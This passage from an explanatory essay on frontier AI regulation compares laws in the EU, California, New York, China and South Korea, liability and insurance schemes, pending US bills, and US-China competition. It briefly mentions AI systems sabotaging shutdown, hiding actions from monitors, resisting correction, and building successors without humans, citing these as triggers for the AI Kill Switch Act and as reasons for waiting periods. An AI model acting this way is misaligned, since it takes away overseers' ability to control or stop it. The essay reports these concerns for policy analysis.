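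The secrecy has continued. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that at the end of October the White House refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement the two had reached in September. One of Conner's open questions is whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, that might explain why Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute.

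The White House accord remains voluntary, but on 3 December its six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

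### China and South Korea

Unlike the EU and California, China requires companies to pass a government check before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public an AI service capable of influencing public opinion must register the model and pass a security assessment. It must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reasonably reliable. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

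These checks were not designed for catastrophic risk, although Chinese officials take that risk seriously. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A government-backed safety framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators require companies to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks like those in California.

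South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any AI system that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meets certain other criteria. They must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which can order a company to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores such an order can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, though the government promised a grace period of at least a year.

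### Does any law set a maximum risk?

| Law or power | Duty | Threshold | Checker | Penalty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, keep models secure | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add others | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
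| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster reporting | Similar to California's | New state office and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| US federal government | No general safety duty; companies must obey export controls | Classified test of hacking ability, for the voluntary scheme | National Security Agency and other agencies | None for staying out of the scheme; civil or criminal for breaking export controls | Used once, through export controls |
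| China's 2023 rules | Register and pass a security assessment | Public services that can influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration | Warnings or suspension | Yes, before or after release |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce risks, report the results | 10²⁶ operations, plus other criteria | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to about $20,000 | It can order a violation to stop |

No law in the table sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. China comes closest to a numerical safety limit, with a recommended technical standard under which at least 90% of a model's sampled answers should pass. But that standard covers matters such as banned content and discrimination, and a model could pass easily and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

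California and New York require AI companies to disclose the limits they set for themselves and to keep to them. A company that ignores its own framework is now breaking the law, not just a voluntary policy. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose Ruth, the engineer who would tolerate one chance in a thousand, persuaded her company to adopt that as its limit. If its analysts estimated a risk of one in 500 and the company went ahead, the attorney general would have a strong case. A rival that had promised only to "sufficiently minimise" the risk could go ahead at one in 50 with much less to fear.

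SB 53 also lets a developer weaken the limits in its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have lawfully dropped its promise to pause even if the promise had been in the framework it keeps for legal purposes.

The EU goes further because the Commission can override a company's judgment, but it decides case by case and has published no limit on acceptable risk. The omission may be deliberate, since a numerical limit would be hard to enforce. The public therefore has to rely on the Commission to be stricter than the companies, and the Commission has not yet had to decide whether to allow a frontier model whose risk the developer considers acceptable.

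Governments' powers to stop a model also mostly apply to its release. The Commission can take a model off the European market, and the Commerce Department can cut off foreign users, but neither action would by itself prevent an American company from training the model or using it in its own laboratory, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

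## What could stronger coercion achieve, and what could go wrong?

The lightest kind of coercion leaves a company free to take risks and makes it pay for the harm afterwards. This often works well, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits after an accident with rules set in advance. He found that lawsuits have the advantage that companies usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, and that courts have work to do only after an accident. But he found that rules work better when a company may not have enough money to pay for all the harm it causes, or may never be sued, for example because the victims can't prove who harmed them.

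An AI catastrophe would be an extreme case of both problems. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Society would gain from any precaution that removes the risk for less than $100 billion. But a company with assets of $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $5 billion and it has no financial reason to spend more. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Even a company worth $2 trillion, the value some expected for Anthropic at its listing, could pay for only 200,000 deaths at $10 million each. Its shares would be worth far less after a disaster of that size, and if humanity went extinct, there would be nobody left to sue.

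### What lawsuits and insurance could still do

Liability could still deter disasters that leave survivors, and Tan argues that this would also make extinction less likely, because the same flaw could cause either a survivable disaster or a fatal one and a developer can't reliably tell in advance which. In Tan's model of two racing sides, liability removes the incentive to race recklessly when it reaches 2D, twice the harm that a disaster does to each side. With the numbers used earlier (an 80% chance that the AI is safe, a deployment cost of 10 and a D of 300), each side deploys for any prize above 12.5. Liability of 600 raises that threshold to 162.5, where the expected prize equals the deployment cost plus the expected harm to both sides. The model counts only the two racers, so a figure that included harm to everyone else would be much higher.

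This works only if a court can collect the full 600. If half of all disasters left nobody to sue, and the company could pay only 200 after the other half, it would deploy for any prize above 37.5. Tan also proposes that the winner share the prize, which makes coming first less important. By the same formula, giving the rival about 46% of a prize of 162.5 would have the same effect as liability of 600. The winner would owe this money only if the AI turned out to be safe, so there would still be courts to enforce the debt. Getting rivals to agree to share would be the main difficulty, especially if they were in different countries.

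Compulsory insurance could make a company pay in advance for harm beyond its own assets, up to the limit of the policy. But insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout describes how insurers can counteract this by charging careless clients more, inspecting them, making them bear part of any loss, or refusing to cover them. Insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, and sometimes they don't. Critics point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

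Trout would therefore limit compulsory catastrophe cover to a few major developers. A single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together, would cover them all, with no competitor to undercut. Trout would also bar each developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, since it would be paying premiums to itself. This arrangement could do a lot about the risk of an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people, but less about the risk of extinction. Nobody would file a claim after extinction, so the insurer would have little financial reason to include that risk in its prices.

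Thezvi quotes Amodei as wanting both regulation and liability, because neither is enough alone. Amodei also thinks that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

### Proposals that would bind a leader who accepts the risk

Suppose Oskar, the hypothetical engineer who would tolerate a 20% risk for the sake of new cures, ran a frontier developer. California's disclosure law would let him go ahead despite that risk as long as his company's own framework allowed it. Several proposals would restrict him more.

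Amodei's own proposals became stricter during 2026. In June, Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws and export controls were "not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In November he set out five principles for a law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises:

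1. Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent experts test models, and the government can block any that it considers unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access.
4. Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.
5. Companies meet mandatory safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

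Risk assessments and evaluators would let others see what Oskar was doing, while blocking powers and thresholds could stop him. How far they restrained him would depend on how much risk the government tolerated. Thezvi supports the principles but worries that companies could game the risk reports and that tests and audits might have no consequences.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a qualified agency could extend the wait considerably. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. The comparison fits because the rule would slow companies most when AI was accelerating its own development. If a new model made research 6% faster, as in the earlier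 example, waiting 90 days to use it would set research back about five days. If the model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would set it back 90 days. Oskar might reply that AI could have been finding cures in all the time he lost.

In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that under the bill, officials would license the independent organisations that assess AI companies, not the companies themselves. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A full licensing system would require Oskar to show that a model was safe enough before going ahead, whereas this bill would require the government to show that it was dangerous. Oskar could argue that a 20%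 risk several years away was not imminent.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House the same month, would require companies to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their systems. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Homeland Security secretary could order a company to use that ability in cases such as when an AI system sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might restrict access or disable one capability before shutting down a whole system. A company that defied an order could be liable for up to $20 million a day. That is far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation, but a company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in about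 $137 million a day.

The bill has gaps that matter for catastrophic risk. It covers only companies that offer an AI system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it might not cover a powerful model that a company kept for its own research. Its emergency powers also generally exclude behaviour in controlled tests, and Anadolu notes that the attack on Hugging Face might not have triggered them. More fundamentally, the government could act only after an incident, when a sufficiently capable system might already be able to resist.

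The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* quotes Casar saying the bill would also immediately halt AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans.

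A person who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. The company could face a "corporate death penalty", which would force it to dissolve (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Oskar would have a strong personal reason to obey, whatever his tolerance for risk. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

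The ban depends heavily on its definition of superintelligence. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which could arguably include models already on sale. The announcement on 23 September described AI that exceeds people across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove a system has this ability before the system uses it.

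| Proposal | When the government could act | What Oskar could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Before a company uses or releases a model | Take any risk that the government allows |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | When a catastrophic risk is imminent | Take serious risks that seem further away |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a dangerous incident | Build and use models until something goes wrong |
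| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Before anyone builds a banned system | Deploy weaker systems with federal approval |

### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Amodei's principles are only an outline. Republican Senator John Kennedy planned his own kill switch bill in September, but senators expected none of the AI bills to move then (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

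The FRONTIER Act is changing the most. As introduced, it covered developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations and would have stopped states from adding certain requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would allow stricter state laws. The new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

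Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. This is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both houses. If every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That would be unusually broad support, but it isn't impossible, because some Republicans have backed proposals to slow AI down.

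### Would officials make better decisions?

Companies know their models far better than any official does, which was one of Shavell's reasons for relying on lawsuits. Karnofsky (2024) writes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but that a mature science of AI risk could take decades, and waiting for it could mean tolerating a lot of risk. Karnofsky suggests that companies treat safety practices like software, by adopting imperfect versions early and revising them often, and that policymakers encourage this. A law could go further and require the revisions. A regulator can demand evidence that a model is safe without knowing how to build a safe one, but it needs enough expertise to recognise bad evidence. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that expertise.

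Big companies may also use regulation to keep small ones out. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, says that when companies with armies of lawyers are regulated, they end up writing the rules and "close the club". Trump has almost the opposite worry. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule is unlikely to both shield the biggest companies from competition and bankrupt them.

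The thresholds in the bills would spare small companies, but not a challenger that had just grown large enough to compete at the frontier. Public money for testing would help that challenger. Large companies also don't always get the rules they want. The technology industry has pushed for a single national standard that overrides state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a bill. Amodei opposes a broad override.

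Laws can also become outdated. Lawfare warns that the definitions in many bills may not fit future models. The FRONTIER Act's threshold, like the EU's, would become a worse guide to danger as methods improved. The AI Kill Switch Act has an additional problem because it covers systems that would cost more than $100 million to develop at current cloud-computing prices. A model could stop being covered simply because computing got cheaper. Congress could let an agency update the thresholds in both bills, as the European Commission can with the EU's.

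A harder problem is that a law might target the wrong kind of danger. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will probably transform society slowly, over decades, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies. If so, policies designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse, in part by increasing inequality. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban if the slow forecast is right. It is a much weaker argument against requiring incident reports and independent tests, which would help show whether the forecast is right. The essay itself recommends that policymakers prioritize reducing uncertainty.

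Governments could also abuse the power to stop an AI company. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control the off switch. For example, a president might threaten to shut down a company because its owner supported an opponent. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a specific incident and let a company appeal in court, but the company would have to obey in the meantime. The danger also exists under current law. In June, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models without disclosing a specific threat. A law with published criteria could protect companies better, provided Congress also limited the government's existing powers.

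Finally, officials may accept as much risk as executives do. Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" and wants the United States to win the AI race. But voters can remove an official, and requiring an official's approval can add safety even if the official is no more cautious than the company. In the example based on the unilateralist's curse, a single company had a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to build a harmful system. If the company also needed approval from an official who was just as likely to make that mistake, but for unrelated reasons, the chance would fall to about 2.5%. It would stay at 16% if both relied on the same faulty evidence. The benefit would also disappear if the official could not only refuse permission but also order a reluctant company to go ahead.

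### Would national rules hand the lead to China?

Every proposal for American law faces the objection that China would keep developing AI. This is the hardest objection to answer, because a country can fix a badly written law by itself but can't make a rival slow down. In An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese report on Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, Trump says the United States will not slow down because doing so would weaken its advantage.

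China has called for cooperation on safety but has not offered to slow down either. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump said in a speech there that AI had some negative aspects that required care, but that the United States would not let "globalist" regulation stifle it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised to cooperate more on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

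The American and Chinese governments had agreed in September to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents, often called a hotline. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the example of AI agents accidentally breaking into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. One government could then use the hotline to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. When they announced the channel, neither government had publicly said what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. A hotline might prevent an AI accident from starting a war, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

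Chip export controls are the main way the United States tries to slow China's AI development. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he wants tighter controls to protect that lead while American companies take more care. The controls have been inconsistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

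The rules tightened in November. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that some overseas data centres now need an American licence to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Members of both parties want to add further limits to the annual defence bill. But stricter controls could make an agreement on safety harder to reach, and China threatened countermeasures just before the Shenzhen summit.

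The disagreement depends on how much a law would reduce the risk from American companies and how much it would raise China's chance of building superintelligence first. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that without new rules American companies have a 90% chance of being first and Chinese companies have a 10% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if American companies are first and 15% if Chinese companies are, so the overall risk is 10.5%. An American law then halves the American risk to 5% but raises China's chance of being first to 30%. The overall risk falls to 8%, so the law helps even though it reduces America's lead. It would increase the overall risk only if it raised China's chance above 55%.

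People who expect national rules merely to shift the lead to China believe either that the rules would make American AI little safer or that they would delay it by far more than a few months. Some also regard Chinese dominance as a disaster in itself, which the calculation leaves out. A short delay is therefore much easier to defend than a long pause by one country, which could use up a lead of 6 to 12 months. Rules that protect models from theft or let outsiders inspect them might cause almost no delay.

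*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that the United States should improve safety both on its own and with China. It names three dangers of a race: the other side might win, the rivalry might lead to war, and humanity might lose control of AI. Winning protects a country only from the first. The paper adds that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, the United States could create the rival it fears by rushing. Slowing the leader may also slow its followers, to the extent that they copy American models. Amodei wants stronger protection against that copying.

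### What can one country check in another?

Sanders compares a possible agreement on AI to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Inspectors could count missiles, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count. Tests of its abilities are also imprecise, so two honest governments could disagree about who was ahead.

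Large data centres are among the easier parts of AI development to check, because their size and electricity use make them hard to hide. Their owners can also prove where the chips are, which Nvidia has begun to require from some overseas cloud companies. But chips can go missing, and US officials spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had smuggled Nvidia chips to China.

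Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, since the same data centre can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. A foreign inspector would see even less evidence of new research ideas or of a company's internal use of a model. An agreement to limit the size of data centres would therefore be much easier to verify than Amodei's waiting period, which would require access to each company's internal records. Neither government seems likely to grant the other that kind of access soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

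Tan adds that inspections can slow a race while the technology is still developing but become less reliable near the end, when one side may be able to break away and finish first. Sharing the prize would help here too, because the side that came second would still gain something.

### Persuasion first, penalties later

Companies may be more open with a regulator they trust, but they also need a reason to obey when obeying is expensive. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed combining persuasion with escalating penalties, which they drew as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base by trying to persuade a company to fix a problem. If the company refuses, the regulator sends a warning, then moves up through civil and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking its licence. The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates. Most cases should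 be resolved by persuasion, because companies know the regulator can impose harsher penalties if they refuse.

American nuclear power works roughly like this, with pressure from other companies at the bottom of the pyramid and a regulator that can close a plant at the top. Federal oversight of AI has little in the middle. The White House accord relies on persuasion, and the government has used export controls to force a withdrawal. Officials who can only ask or shut a product down may do too little about a moderate problem or far too much. The graduated orders in the AI Kill Switch Act would add some intermediate steps, and the European Union already has several.

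Ayres and Braithwaite also described enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and the regulator approves them and punishes violations. California punishes companies that violate their own frameworks, but it doesn't require them to get the frameworks approved. If it did, Oskar could still propose a 20% limit on risk, but the regulator could reject it.

The pyramid relies on the regulator learning from how a company responds to each problem, so it suits problems that happen often and do limited damage, but not a mistake that nobody survives. A regulator could reasonably begin with a warning when a company reports an incident late, but the company would need permission in advance for a step that might be irreversible, such as letting a model design its successor unaided. The regulator would also have to move up the pyramid faster than companies develop new models.

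### How much might intervention reduce the risk?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on how much 24 kinds of AI risk would fall if companies and governments adopted "pragmatic mitigations" instead of continuing as before for five years. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

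| Result | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with roughly a 10% or higher chance of catastrophe | 18 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The five risks that stayed above 10% were dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The experts gave competition between developers a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, but 10% or less with mitigations, so they apparently thought that practical measures could make the race considerably less dangerous. But even with the mitigations, they gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

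These are only estimates, and $100 billion of damage is far less severe than extinction. The experts also assumed that people would carry out the mitigations and did not compare laws with voluntary measures, so their answers support doing more but don't show how much of the improvement would require coercion. Concentration of power is a particular concern in designing a law, because a government that gained control over frontier AI could increase that risk while reducing others.
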